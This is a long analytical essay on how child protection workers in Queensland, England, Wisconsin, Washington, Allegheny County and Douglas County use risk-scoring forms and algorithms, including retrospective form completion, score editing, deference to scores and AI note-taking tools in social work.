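An observer's background also affects what they notice. Whittaker had been a child protection social worker and told the teams so, partly to reduce their suspicion, but his experience made conditions in the office seem normal to him. When he presented early findings at a conference, a listener from outside social work remarked on how shocking they were, and he re-examined his data. None of the Allegheny researchers had worked in child welfare, so they may have noticed more oddities but had more trouble understanding them. Christin argues that two ethnographers with different backgrounds will never collect exactly the same data, and that they should explain how their position shaped what they found. Readers can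 then make a rough allowance for it.

### Open agencies, short visits and changing tools

Agencies that admit researchers may differ from those that don't. Officials who are proud of their county's tool, or who regularly publish documents about it, have less reason to worry about letting researchers in. In response to the concern that such agencies are unrepresentative, Kawakami and colleagues say they expect the problems they saw in Allegheny to be fairly common elsewhere, and they hope such access will become normal. Eiermann and colleagues state that evidence from one county limits how far their findings apply.

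Whittaker distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Statistical generalisation means estimating how common something is in a population, which a study of one or two offices can't do. Analytic generalisation means applying an explanation to other settings where the same conditions hold. For example, if screeners in one office avoid overrides because of the paperwork, researchers can look for the same behaviour wherever overrides take a lot of paperwork. This seems a fair defence of small studies, as long as nobody turns their findings into percentages for the whole country. Selection also affects how much a finding suggests about other agencies. If agencies that admit researchers tend to be better run, confusion about a score in one of them is a worrying sign for the rest, while good practice there is less reassuring.

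Short and long studies differ less in hours of fieldwork than in calendar time. The Allegheny team spent about 37.5 hours on observations and interviews. Saxena and Guha observed 25 meetings scheduled for 90 minutes and 55 that lasted an hour, which comes to about 92 hours over two years, not counting interviews. The longer period mainly let them observe later stages of cases. Meetings held many months into a case revealed more about how policy, the courts and the algorithms interacted than early meetings did, because staff in early meetings didn't yet know enough about the family.

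Ethnographers usually continue until they keep seeing the same things, which Christin calls saturation, but a researcher with permission for only two weeks has to stop when it ends. The Allegheny team partly made up for this by analysing the first visit before the second and adding interview questions on topics that had come up repeatedly. Many of the workers had also used the tool for years, though the researchers relied on the workers' memories of that time. Long studies can have gaps as well. Whittaker did much of his observation of the local authority teams during university holidays, when schools were closed and referrals may have been fewer. He noticed no difference, and the practitioners didn't mention one.

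A tool can also change while keeping the same name. In 2018 Allegheny County added the type of allegation to the data its model uses, partly because workers had asked for it. A screener who complained in 2017 that the score did not reflect the current allegation was describing a different model from the one her colleagues used in 2019. In *Algorithms as culture* (2017), Seaver argues that researchers should expect such changes. He treats an algorithm as an unstable object that depends on the practices of the people who engage with it, including outside researchers. This advice is useful for fieldwork, but it doesn't help readers determine whether a finding still holds.

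Eiermann and colleagues deal with the problem by listing what changed in Douglas County. They began collecting data soon after the county introduced the score, to study a period of transition. The county has since updated the tool, and the screening teams moved to virtual meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 2020 and 2025, the rate at which the county screened reports in fell by 8 to 10 percent, as it tried to correct for the over-reporting of families of colour.

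## Child protection forms completed after the decision

American child welfare agencies began using risk assessment forms in the 1980s to reduce bias and standardise decisions, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022). Similar forms spread to other countries, and researchers in Australia and the United States have studied how workers fill them in.

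Like a probation checklist, a scored child protection form converts the points for each item into a risk level. Designers ideally base the points, or weights, on research into which facts preceded further abuse. The agency's rules then set the response to each level. Under the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), workers in Washington State rated overall risk from 0 to 5. For ratings of 0 to 2, the worker reviewed the family's past contact with the agency and contacted people who knew the family, but didn't have to see the child. Ratings of 3 to 5 also required face-to-face interviews with the child and the caretaker.

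The worker should gather facts, answer the form's items and find the risk level before she decides, so that the form can correct a hasty impression. If she fills in the form after deciding, it can correct that impression only if she is willing to reopen the decision.

### Queensland's risk form

*Child Protection Practitioners and Decision Making Tools* (Gillingham and Humphreys, 2010) reports ethnographic research in Queensland's Department of Child Safety. Staff there used four Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools, developed by the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin, when taking in and investigating reports. They did not use the tools as the designers intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

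Gillingham (2009) looked more closely at one of these tools, the family risk evaluation tool. It was meant to direct services to the children who most needed them, but failed to do so because practitioners didn't use it when making decisions. They saw it as "just another form to fill in".

A worker may complete a form before making a decision and still ignore the result, which is symbolic compliance. But a busy worker has little reason to complete a form early if it won't affect her decision, and it is easier to fill in once the investigation has supplied the answers.

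In *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), Gillingham found that the tools may impair professional development, and stressed the importance of how an organisation regards its tools in relation to practitioners' expertise. *Child protection decision making* (2011), a blog post about the paper, reports that new practitioners got the most value from the tools. The two findings are compatible, because a novice who doesn't know what to do may well start with the form and so get less practice at forming her own judgment. If so, completing the form after the decision would be mainly a habit of experienced staff.

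Other Queensland workers were more positive. Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017), in *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, interviewed 30 frontline practitioners at three non-government agencies. The practitioners used a range of tools and found them supportive. Some of the difference may be because they worked outside the department that investigates families. Some may also be due to the use of interviews, since a worker can sincerely call a form supportive and still fill it in after making the decision.

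The department has since dropped the risk form. Better Care Network's *Queensland child safety department ditches racially biased screening tool* reports that it did so after preliminary findings about the tool's accuracy for Indigenous and non-Indigenous children. Queensland Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making* policy of August 2022 already omitted the form from its list. The policy version in force since April 2025 covers only a safety assessment and separate strengths and needs assessments for children and parents.

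Research on bias is hard to reconcile with accounts of a form that nobody used. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* examined records of children investigated in 2018. It concluded that practitioners' discretion did not mitigate the form's racial bias, and that the bias added to the overrepresentation of Indigenous children in child protection. A form with no influence on decisions could hardly have had that effect. Practice may have changed in the decade between the studies, or the risk level may have determined what happened to a family later, even when the investigating worker had ignored it.

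### Deadlines in England

English social workers filled in forms that had boxes for text and no risk total, so they could not adjust their answers to reach a particular score. The forms were part of the Integrated Children's System, a government specification for electronic case records that organised their work as a series of forms with deadlines. In the late 2000s, they had seven working days to complete an initial assessment, a short inquiry into whether a child needed help.

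In *Performing "Initial Assessment"* (2010), Karen Broadhurst, David Wastell, Sue White and colleagues argued that the deadlines and inflexible software encouraged shortcuts, and that the system's design therefore created conditions for error.

A manager can check whether a form was completed on time without reading it. Suppose a social worker has seven days to complete an assessment but can't visit the family until the sixth. She makes up her mind during the visit and has one day left to write an assessment that reads as though she had weighed the evidence all week. The office still meets its target if she finishes on time.

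*Clinical Judgement and Decision-Making in Children's Social Work* (Kirkman and Melrose, 2014), a later analysis of how English authorities handle new referrals, found that time and workload pressure makes social workers rely more on intuition. Social workers who decide quickly by intuition fill in the form afterwards, so one would expect more retrospective completion in the busiest offices.

Official thinking had changed by then. *The SAAF Study* reports that Eileen Munro, who led a review of the English system from 2010, concluded that more regulation and procedure had not improved assessments. She recommended developing social workers' professional judgment instead.

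### A form filled in on Friday

An invented case shows how a worker can fit a scored form to a decision without writing anything false. A caseworker, Priya, visits a mother with three children. The youngest, who is 14 months old, barely makes a sound in an hour. That evening Priya and her supervisor agree to open a case, which means monthly visits.

On Friday the caseworker fills in the form, because she can't open a case on the computer without it. A total score of 0 to 3 means closing the matter, 4 to 6 means closing it with a referral to a local support service, and 7 to 10 means opening a case.

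| Item and points | What Priya knows | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier investigations (one = 1, more = 2) | There were two | 2 | 2 |
| Three or more children (1) | There are three | 1 | 1 |
| A child under two (1) | The youngest is 14 months old | 1 | 1 |
| Violence between adults this year (2) | Police came to a loud argument; nobody was hurt | 2 | 2 |
| A parent has a drink problem (2) | The mother drinks at weekends; a neighbour says more often | 0 | 0 |
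| Unsafe housing (1) | The children's bedroom has mould | 0 | 1 |
| Parent doesn't cooperate (1) | She missed two appointments and kept the third | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 |

The worker's first total is 6, one point short. She rechecks the answers that could have gone either way and stops at the one about mould. Mould is bad for a baby's lungs, so she can fairly answer "unsafe", which raises the total to 7.

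The first three items are matters of record and add up to 4 regardless of Priya's judgment. The other four are ambiguous, which gives 16 possible combinations of answers. Ten of these total 7 or more, and six total between 4 and 6. Priya can therefore use the form to justify either opening a case or making a referral, but not closing the matter, because no honest set of answers totals less than 4.

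The file shows a form completed at 2:10 on Friday with a total of 7, and a case opened at 2:15 "in line with assessed risk". It contains nothing about Tuesday's conversation, and the form has no item about a silent toddler. An auditor would reasonably conclude that the form was completed before the decision. An analyst with thousands of such files would find almost no overrides and might infer that workers defer to the score.

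If many workers decided first and adjusted their answers later, totals of 7 might be unusually common and totals of 6 unusually rare. But cautious workers who give the higher answer whenever a family is near the threshold would produce the same pattern.

Similar problems occur in other occupations. Probation officers may file risk forms they never use, and insurance adjusters can change a valuation by choosing different injury codes.

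### Scores edited to fit in Wisconsin

Staff at the Wisconsin agency that Saxena and Guha studied also filled in a form to get the result they wanted. The form, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), has 104 items about a foster child. Its designers meant it to help the people around the child share information and plan care. An algorithm now also uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and set the foster parents' payment. Caseworkers complete the form with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new placement, and then every six months.

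Staff and foster parents know that foster parents are paid more for children with greater needs. One supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child would demand the same for the next, and that case managers came under pressure to score children higher. Caseworkers also exaggerated needs to keep a placement going, because good foster homes are scarce and moving between them is bad for children. The payment falls when a child's behaviour improves, so an accurate score can cut the income of the foster parents who have helped the most.

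When the algorithm recommended a residential centre but the centres were full, staff sometimes changed the scores to match a group home or foster home that was less able to meet the child's needs.

A third kind of edit is harder to criticise. One consultant described a child who has a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, when a foster parent has to stop working to provide care. The form covers only the previous 30 days, so staff edit the scores before the holidays. This gives a better idea of the month ahead, although the answers misreport the previous 30 days.

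New caseworkers learn from experienced ones how to raise a payment without attracting attention. As a result, the data no longer reflect the children's mental health needs, and anyone who later plans services from the data will be relying on negotiated figures.

Since Saxena and Guha interviewed few case managers, much of the evidence about pressure on them comes from their supervisors and advisers. Interviews also can't establish how many scores staff changed. But the supervisors spoke openly about the practice, which means that local managers knew about it.

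### Washington's scores and the caseworkers' notes

Saxena and colleagues also compared scores with written notes, reusing data on 2,000 cases from an older study in Washington State. The original researchers had coded the risks in the caseworkers' notes as numbers, and they had the WARM ratings for the same cases. Eleven items appeared in both sources.

The forms often did not match the case notes. Caseworkers marked "no risk" on the form in 31.5 percent of cases whose notes described an unsafe home. The figure was 27.2 percent for economic hardship and 22.6 percent for a lack of basic resources, but only 3.7 percent for medical evidence of neglect. The largest mismatch was in the opposite direction, with caseworkers marking a moderate or higher risk on the form in 45.4 percent of cases whose notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect himself or herself.

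Saxena and colleagues point out that these percentages are not error rates for WARM, because the same caseworker wrote the notes and filled in the form. Both records can be right. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, and write in the notes that the child is now safe because the mother has acted to protect her. The records may also come from different points in the investigation. The published table gives percentages without numbers of cases, so the 25 percent mismatch for medical evidence of sexual abuse could be based on very few children. Saxena and colleagues present the findings as initial results from work in progress.

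The mismatch doesn't show whether the form or the decision came first. A worker who fits a form to her decision needs the overall rating to support that decision, but she has no particular reason to make each item match her notes.

Saxena and colleagues also built a statistical model that classified overall risk from the individual items. The parent's "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors, and each additional point of risk on that item multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5. They see this as a way for bias to enter, since a parent who gets on badly with a caseworker may appear dangerous on the form.

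Another possible explanation is that caseworkers complete the form after the decision. If a caseworker has already formed a view of the family and rates the items to match, the ratings will tend to rise and fall together. Ratings of cooperation did correlate at 0.5 or more with other subjective ratings of the quality of care. But some parents really are worse than others in several respects at once, and the correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

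More than 30 states adopted WARM, and developers have turned it into more complex algorithms. Answers that workers chose to fit a decision they had already made may then become training data. If a developer trained a model on Priya's file, the data would link the mould to opening a case but would not include the silent toddler.

### Why workers fill in the form last

Saxena and Guha prefer to call most of the retrospective completion in Wisconsin "repair work", because staff were trying to make a badly designed payment system work for the children. Retrospective completion can also look like evasion, in which workers protect their discretion from a tool that managers imposed to limit it, and the Wisconsin caseworkers who taught newcomers to avoid attention were certainly hiding something. Evasion is a poor explanation where supervisors know about the practice and describe it to a visiting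 researcher.

A more charitable explanation is that the work has to happen in this order. Priya couldn't answer the questions about housing or drinking until she had visited, and most people would form an opinion during an hour in a family's home. Many decisions also develop gradually, so there is no single moment before which a worker could complete the form. She may lean one way after the phone call, change her mind at the house and settle the matter with her supervisor. The accounting clerks Suchman studied also completed their records after working out what had happened, and their firm still paid the right bills. *Decide if a child is in need of protection*, a page in Queensland Child Safety's current practice manual, tells staff to gather all the relevant information and then make a professional judgment.

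This explains why the form comes late, but accountability better explains why Priya changed an answer. If a child dies, someone will check whether the worker completed the form and followed its result, so she needs the result to match her decision. If so, workers would probably take care over the parts that auditors check and neglect the rest. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, a review of research on neglect cases, provides a hint of this. It reports that workers only partially completed some sections, such as the one on environmental factors. The researchers who found this suspected a lack of training, but another study found that training did not eliminate inconsistent practice.

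These motives probably coexist, and a single worker may have all of them in one week. Whether the form can still change the decision matters more for the family than the worker's motive does.

A form completed after the decision can sometimes change what the worker does next. Suppose Priya had decided on Tuesday to close the matter. On Friday, she could not have completed the form honestly and scored below 4, so she would have had to make a referral, record an override or talk to her supervisor again. A question can also reveal missing information. If she had never asked about violence, the blank item might have prompted her to make another call.

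Some evidence suggests that forms can influence workers who don't follow the instructions exactly. The same review cites a finding that social workers were more likely to transfer neglect cases for ongoing support when they used a tool that emphasised future risk. But the review found only three studies on the subject and describes the evidence as too scarce for a clear conclusion.

The Wisconsin agency also had a form that staff liked. They scored it together in meetings, across seven domains that cover a child's trauma and relationships. One supervisor told Saxena and Guha that the tool brought the conversation back when it drifted and let her connect one domain with another. Only one person in each team learned the scoring rules, so the others were free to discuss the family. The agency had paid for extensive training and set aside time for the meetings, so these benefits were not due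 to the form alone.

A form completed after the decision is most likely to prompt the worker to reconsider if some of its items are hard to answer in a way that simply fits her decision, and if she completes it before telling the family or the court. Priya's form met the first condition only in part, because it would have stopped her from closing the matter but not from opening a case.

### Notes drafted by AI

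British social workers now have software that writes part of the record for them: it records and transcribes conversations, and can summarise them. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that dozens of English local authorities are piloting tools that summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates. One product was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to Parker (2026) in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about a study by her employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute.

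The Institute, an independent research body, published the study in February 2026. Its researchers worked with 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company. They held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools but also with managers and technical experts, one of the researchers said in a webinar (CELCIS, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*).

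Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said they had halved the time they spent producing documents, although others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

The social workers used the tools in very different ways. Parker reports that some wanted only a transcript while others also used the summaries, and that some dictated notes while travelling between appointments. Some spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. They had caught garbled names and false reports that a person had considered suicide. Parker adds that a persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder to notice than a plain mistake. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors the social workers missed.

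Stephen Morgan, service director at Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note, take responsibility for it and copy it into the case system themselves. First-line managers also check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. The managers' check could catch generic writing but would miss a false statement written in a natural style.

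Morgan calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist, and says the council doesn't ask it to analyse anything. But he also describes it producing a list of actions from a supervision meeting, which, unlike typing what was said, requires selecting what counts as an action. Even a summary without recommendations requires such selection.

Whether the worker makes her judgment before or after a record exists therefore depends on how she uses the tool. If she dictates her conclusions in the car after a visit, she has already made her judgment, much as Priya had. If she records the visit and opens a summary that evening, she reads an account of the family before writing her own. Priya risked slanting the record to support her judgment, but a worker who starts from a summary may let it shape what she concludes, especially if she used to work out what she thought while writing her notes.

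If Priya had recorded Tuesday's visit, the summary would probably have covered the mould, the argument and the missed appointments, because people talked about them. It would have left out the toddler, who said nothing. Editing the draft for accuracy wouldn't necessarily fix that omission, since every sentence could be true.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a related limitation in using language models to read case notes. The researchers worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to track families' progress, using Llama 3.1, now an old model, and a program that sorts text by topic. The tools could pick up signs of progress on a family's goals, but they missed developments that took social work training to recognise, which is where practitioners would most have wanted help. A newer model might do better, but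 it couldn't recover observations that nobody had written down.

An authority could protect the worker's own judgment with little extra work by having her write two or three sentences about the visit before she opens the summary. If it also kept the software's first draft, researchers could compare her initial view with the draft and her changes to it, which they can't do from the completed form alone. The drafts would contain intimate and sometimes false statements about families, so the authority would need a good reason to keep them and a date for deleting them.

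## Observing call screeners in Allegheny County

In August 2016, the Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff choose which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. The tool takes most of its data from records the county already holds, so call screeners can change much less of the input than a caseworker in Wisconsin, who could raise a child's score by changing her answers on a form.

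Staff have that choice only for "general protective services" reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) gives neglect, truancy and parents' substance use as examples. The county must investigate every report in the other legal category, child protective services.

### From the call to the decision

The screener takes the call, records the allegations, checks the names against the county's data warehouse and adds other members of the household. She then clicks once to score every child on the report from 1 to 20 by the estimated chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. The screener sees only the highest score, so a report on two children who score 12 and 16 appears as a 16. She weighs this score alongside the allegations and the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. Her supervisor makes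 the decision, or sends the report back if it contains too little information.

Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) adds that staff must run the tool before finalising a decision, and that investigators never see the score. At the time, a typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process, and the county had 23 screener posts.

Some scores come with a default decision. The first version of the tool marked the highest-scoring reports as "mandatory screen-ins", but supervisors could override that decision. The second version added a default for closing low-risk reports, and Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes a broader rule for closing them.

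| Rules in force | Investigate unless a supervisor overrides | Close unless a supervisor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| First version, August 2016 to November 2018 | Score of 18 or more | No such rule |
| Second version, from November 2018 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less, with every child 12 or older |
| April 2024 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, with every child 7 or older |

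In late 2018, the software set no default for a report about a nine-year-old who scored 12. By 2024, it would have preselected closing the report. Such a default stands unless a supervisor changes it. To close a high-scoring report, the supervisor must also write a justification. Supervisors often closed high-scoring reports under the first version of the tool, when they sent only 61 percent of the "mandatory" reports for investigation.

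Kawakami and colleagues don't name the version they studied or date their visits. They write that the tool had been in use for about half a decade, which suggests they visited around 2021, well after the second version arrived. A chart published by Allegheny County DHS labels scores from July 2019 to December 2020 as version 3, so the workers may have been using that one. The tool still appears to be in use. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense in October 2026 but didn't give a version number or the current default rules.

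The office has not always followed the official order. In late 2017, call volume rose while some staff were on medical leave and others had left. The remaining screeners began using only the allegations to sort reports into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. When they ran the tool on reports from the "probably not serious" pile, sometimes a week or two later, some of the scores were high.

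This workaround made sense if a screener's first reading of an allegation was a good guide to urgency. Frontline managers didn't report the workaround, and Allegheny County DHS admitted that it was lucky to find out. The county has since monitored how long reports wait for a score and a decision. This can show when a score came late, but not how staff use scores that come on time.

### Thirty-two calls and fourteen supervisors' decisions

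Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the office. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched everyone except two supervisors at work. A companion paper, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), reports that seven workers took part in the first visit and ten in the second, and that four took part in both. All the supervisors and four of the screeners had held their jobs for at least five years.

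Only seven of the 32 calls the researchers observed led to a recommendation made with the tool. The two supervisors they observed worked much faster, making 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six and a half minutes. At that speed, a supervisor must rely heavily on what the screener has written, so the score can also affect the supervisor's decision indirectly by changing the screener's recommendation.

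### Bets, reruns and shared opinions

The protocol assigns each report to one screener and one supervisor, but staff sat close together in an open office, overheard one another and talked about difficult reports. One supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. The name on a file therefore doesn't reliably show whose judgment went into the decision. This makes it harder to compare individual screeners, as the county's impact evaluation did when it looked for greater consistency in the decisions of 11 screeners and found no change.

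Screeners also recalled betting on scores. After reading a family's history, a screener would announce the score she expected and then run the tool. This resembles the rule at the invented Alder office, where screeners commit to a judgment before they see the score. But a screener who bets is predicting the tool's output, which may differ from her own view of the danger to the child. She quickly learns whether she guessed correctly, but not whether the score was a good estimate.

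Other workers experimented more directly, by running the tool with and without a relative included in the case. One screener had just said that allegations had no effect on the score. As the researchers watched, the screener reran an old truancy report with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse, and the score went up. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data, and such surprises made some workers distrust the tool. A rerun made out of curiosity could look the same in the software's log as one made to get a lower score.

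One worker did adjust entries with the score in mind. This person believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if they might raise it unfairly. The county had deliberately told staff little about the model to prevent this kind of manipulation, but the worker had guessed correctly. Any screener could also look up the model's variables, which the county had published online. Only one worker described holding back in this way, and nobody counted how often it happened.

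Workers said they decided whether to override the score mainly based on the details of the allegations and the family's circumstances. In one case, the score appeared high because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers overrode it. In another, they investigated despite a low score because a visiting relative worried them.

Several workers used the score selectively. All four supervisors and four of the screeners said it helped when they were unsure. One screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Another found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where she suspected her own standards might distort her judgment. Workers generally disregarded scores from about 10 to 14, because a mid-range score with no explanation gave them little to act on.

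### Agreement without trust

An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden the high-risk default. Some workers had attended these meetings and others had only heard about them. None knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but they felt they had overridden too often in some months. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. One worker described helping screeners who asked whether they really had to send on a high-scoring report with a minor allegation, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

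The designers intended the written justification to make workers stop and think, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Those who received replies often found them dismissive, because they tended to explain why the score was right, and some stopped sending comments. Workers who agreed with a high score avoided both the writing and the attention.

This deference isn't automation bias, because the worker has noticed the problem and still follows the score. Training her to spot the tool's mistakes would therefore not change her decision. She would need an easier way to disagree, or some assurance that managers wouldn't hold it against her.

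The evidence on the monthly meetings comes from workers, who could have mistaken a routine review for a warning. But the county's account suggests that they understood management fairly well. In 2019 Allegheny County DHS wrote that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and that it was considering a stronger approach. The county had reason to want more agreement, because many of the high-scoring reports that supervisors closed concerned older children at risk. The allegations didn't feel like abuse to the screeners, but hospital data indicated that these children faced a raised risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The pressure may therefore have led to some worthwhile investigations.

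Supervisors also faced pressure not to investigate. Caseworkers complained about having to investigate reports that seemed harmless, and supervisors couldn't easily cite a high score as the reason, because caseworkers don't see the scores. The researchers watched one supervisor close a report with a score of 13, reasoning that the caseworkers already had enough to do.

Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They may be right, but memory is weak evidence of a trend over several years, and override records would be a better test. Allegheny County DHS wrote in 2024 that supervisors still regularly overrode the defaults.

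### "I have to recommend it"

One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observations, however, the same screener was about to recommend closing a report, saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead, explaining, "I have to recommend it." The score was below the mandatory threshold, so no rule required this.

From the interview alone, the researchers would have concluded that the tool didn't influence this screener. They could not have found the mistake in the decision record, which would show only a high score and a matching recommendation. They saw the change because they were there before the score appeared and had already asked the screener to think aloud.

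The episode has other possible explanations. The researcher's presence may have affected the screener, or thinking aloud may have made a passing inclination sound like a decision. It is also a single case. If it was one of the seven recommendations the researchers observed, then one in seven changed, but that sample is too small to establish a rate. The episode is still a good reason to doubt other workers who said they ignored the score, including one who said, "I decide whatever I think."

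The same doubt applies to an earlier survey. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, included a survey of screeners in February 2017. According to the summary by Allegheny County DHS, 72 percent said they used the tool at least occasionally, and 11 percent, or about two people in a unit of roughly 20, said they always did. The survey measured how much screeners thought they used the tool, and it may have influenced them more than they thought.

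The researchers observed the changed recommendation, the rerun of the truancy report and the supervisor's decision to spare the caseworkers. Workers told them about the bets and the monthly meetings. Several workers independently described the pressure to agree, so it probably wasn't one person's grievance. The visits can't show how often the pressure affected high-scoring reports.

### Which people human-centred design started with

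The tool's designers present it as a successful example of human-centred design. They point to the county's ownership of the code, its published methods, an independent ethical review, and community meetings that began before the tool was introduced. They argue that such design has to start with the agency's leaders, who control the whole system.

Leadership mattered, because without it the county might never have paid for independent evaluations or let outside researchers into the office. But Kawakami and colleagues started with the people who use the tool every day and found that many felt they had little say in it. In their own account, the designers mention screeners mainly as staff who were at first slow to respond to the scores, though they also acknowledge that a score without an explanation may not satisfy screeners.

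The county sometimes acted on what screeners said. It added the type of allegation to the model and dropped a second prediction, of whether someone would report the child again, partly because staff didn't think the reports that scored high on it needed investigating. Training is harder to judge. Every screener who answered the 2017 survey felt adequately prepared, but the workers Kawakami and colleagues met later could recall little from their training beyond how to run the tool and view the score. Some of these workers had joined after the survey, and screeners could feel prepared to use the tool without knowing how it worked.

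Allegheny County DHS cited the observations in 2024 as evidence that screeners use the tool with caution, and concluded that its use had been "prudent". The same study also reports that some screeners felt pressed to follow the score. This weakens the county's conclusion, because a worker who follows a score to avoid trouble isn't exercising caution about the tool. The county planned a training module for new staff and individual feedback on overrides, including those that improve decisions. That could help screeners learn when to disagree with the score, but if they hear mostly about overrides that went badly, they may experience the feedback as a more personal version of the monthly meeting.

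### Trying out changes on paper

During the same visits, the researchers asked 12 of the workers about ten possible changes to the tool, most illustrated with sketches. Eight workers discussed a version that would let them add or remove information before calculating a score, and all eight expected it to help. Six of eight liked a display of the information the tool had and hadn't used. But Kawakami and colleagues also found discomfort among the workers with some basic assumptions of statistical prediction, such as judging a family by the outcomes of similar past cases.

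These are opinions about sketches, and workers may like a feature that doesn't improve their decisions. Letting screeners remove information would make their improvised reruns an official feature. A screener could then correct a score that wrongly counted a dead relative or an absent father. She could also keep removing people until the score matched the decision she had already made, so the county would need to record what she removed and why.

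## Recorded screening meetings in Douglas County

Douglas County is a wealthy outer suburb of Denver. Unlike Allegheny County, it makes most of its screening decisions in team meetings, where caseworkers have to persuade one another.

Eiermann and colleagues could transcribe 41 of the 52 meetings, and those 41 covered 207 reports. They write that a "subset" of these reports went to the teams that could see a risk score in the county's trial, but they don't give the number. Nobody can work out how often the score changed a decision without that number.

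The paper doesn't date the meetings either, but the researchers started soon after the tool was introduced. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a project page by the tool's developers, the year-long trial began in February 2019, so the meetings probably took place in 2019 or early 2020. None of the paper's four authors helped develop the tool, though they thank two county officials for comments on drafts.

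### Twelve minutes a report

*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), a report by the developers, describes the official procedure. Two or three "RED teams" (for "read, evaluate, direct") met each morning to review the previous day's reports. Each team had at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, drawn from a pool of about 40 staff, and had to reach a consensus.

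Before the tool was in use, the teams handled about 85 percent of reports. The rest included emergencies, which couldn't wait for a meeting, so the recordings show how staff dealt with less urgent reports. The score couldn't have helped with emergencies, because the tool ran only once a day. Reports that arrived after five o'clock had no score the next morning, and teams sometimes guessed the missing scores.

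| Stage | What the team did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| History | Looked up the family's earlier contact with child protection and the parents' court records | 3.1 minutes |
| Report | Read what the teacher, police officer or relative had reported | 4.5 minutes |
| Deliberation | Discussed the report and reached a first decision | 2.8 minutes |
| Score | Opened the score, if the team had access, and made the final decision | Not given |

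Reports took 12.2 minutes on average, ranging from one minute to 40. The first three stages accounted for 10.4 minutes of the average, which left 1.7 for the score and everything else. In the few reports that took less than five minutes, the family usually had no history and the allegation was clearly too minor or concerned only the past.

Most reports were harder. Callers left out important details, or parents were fighting over custody and had reasons to accuse each other. Some families had such long records that it was difficult to tell which parts mattered.

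### Why the score came last

About three months before the launch, the developers ran mock meetings with caseworkers, supervisors and managers. Staff made decisions about recent reports, saw the scores, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what had happened to the families. They strongly agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the allegation, and several times they said they would have thought differently without a score.

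The county then had to choose when teams should see the score. Showing it before the discussion might save time and stop a team from becoming attached to its own view, but it might also lead staff to investigate every high score without thinking. For four weeks before the trial, all teams received scores, at first before the discussion and later after it. The county chose to show them after the team had reached a decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues don't report whether the timing changed teams' decisions.

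This order, like the one at the invented Alder office, protects the team's own judgment, but it may also make the score easier to dismiss. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The analysis didn't compare different orders, and the task was a puzzle rather than a child protection decision. Still, a team that has just reached a decision through discussion may well be more confident than one person working alone.

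Showing the score first may not save time. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in radiology, found that asking for a provisional decision before showing the AI's output did not lengthen the task.

### Three responses to a score

When the score matched their decision, caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on. One caseworker, for example, said a low score "sounds about right." Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a matching score.

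Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that ..." Another team couldn't decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, and the report's score of 8 didn't help. Workers in Allegheny also disregarded middling scores, so this response doesn't seem to be unique to Douglas County. It limits the tool's usefulness, because a team may get a middling score when it most wants help.

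The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and reached 35 percent at a score of 20. A team could have agreed to investigate any report above, say, 10 percent, but the transcripts contain no such rule, and caseworkers discussed only the score itself.

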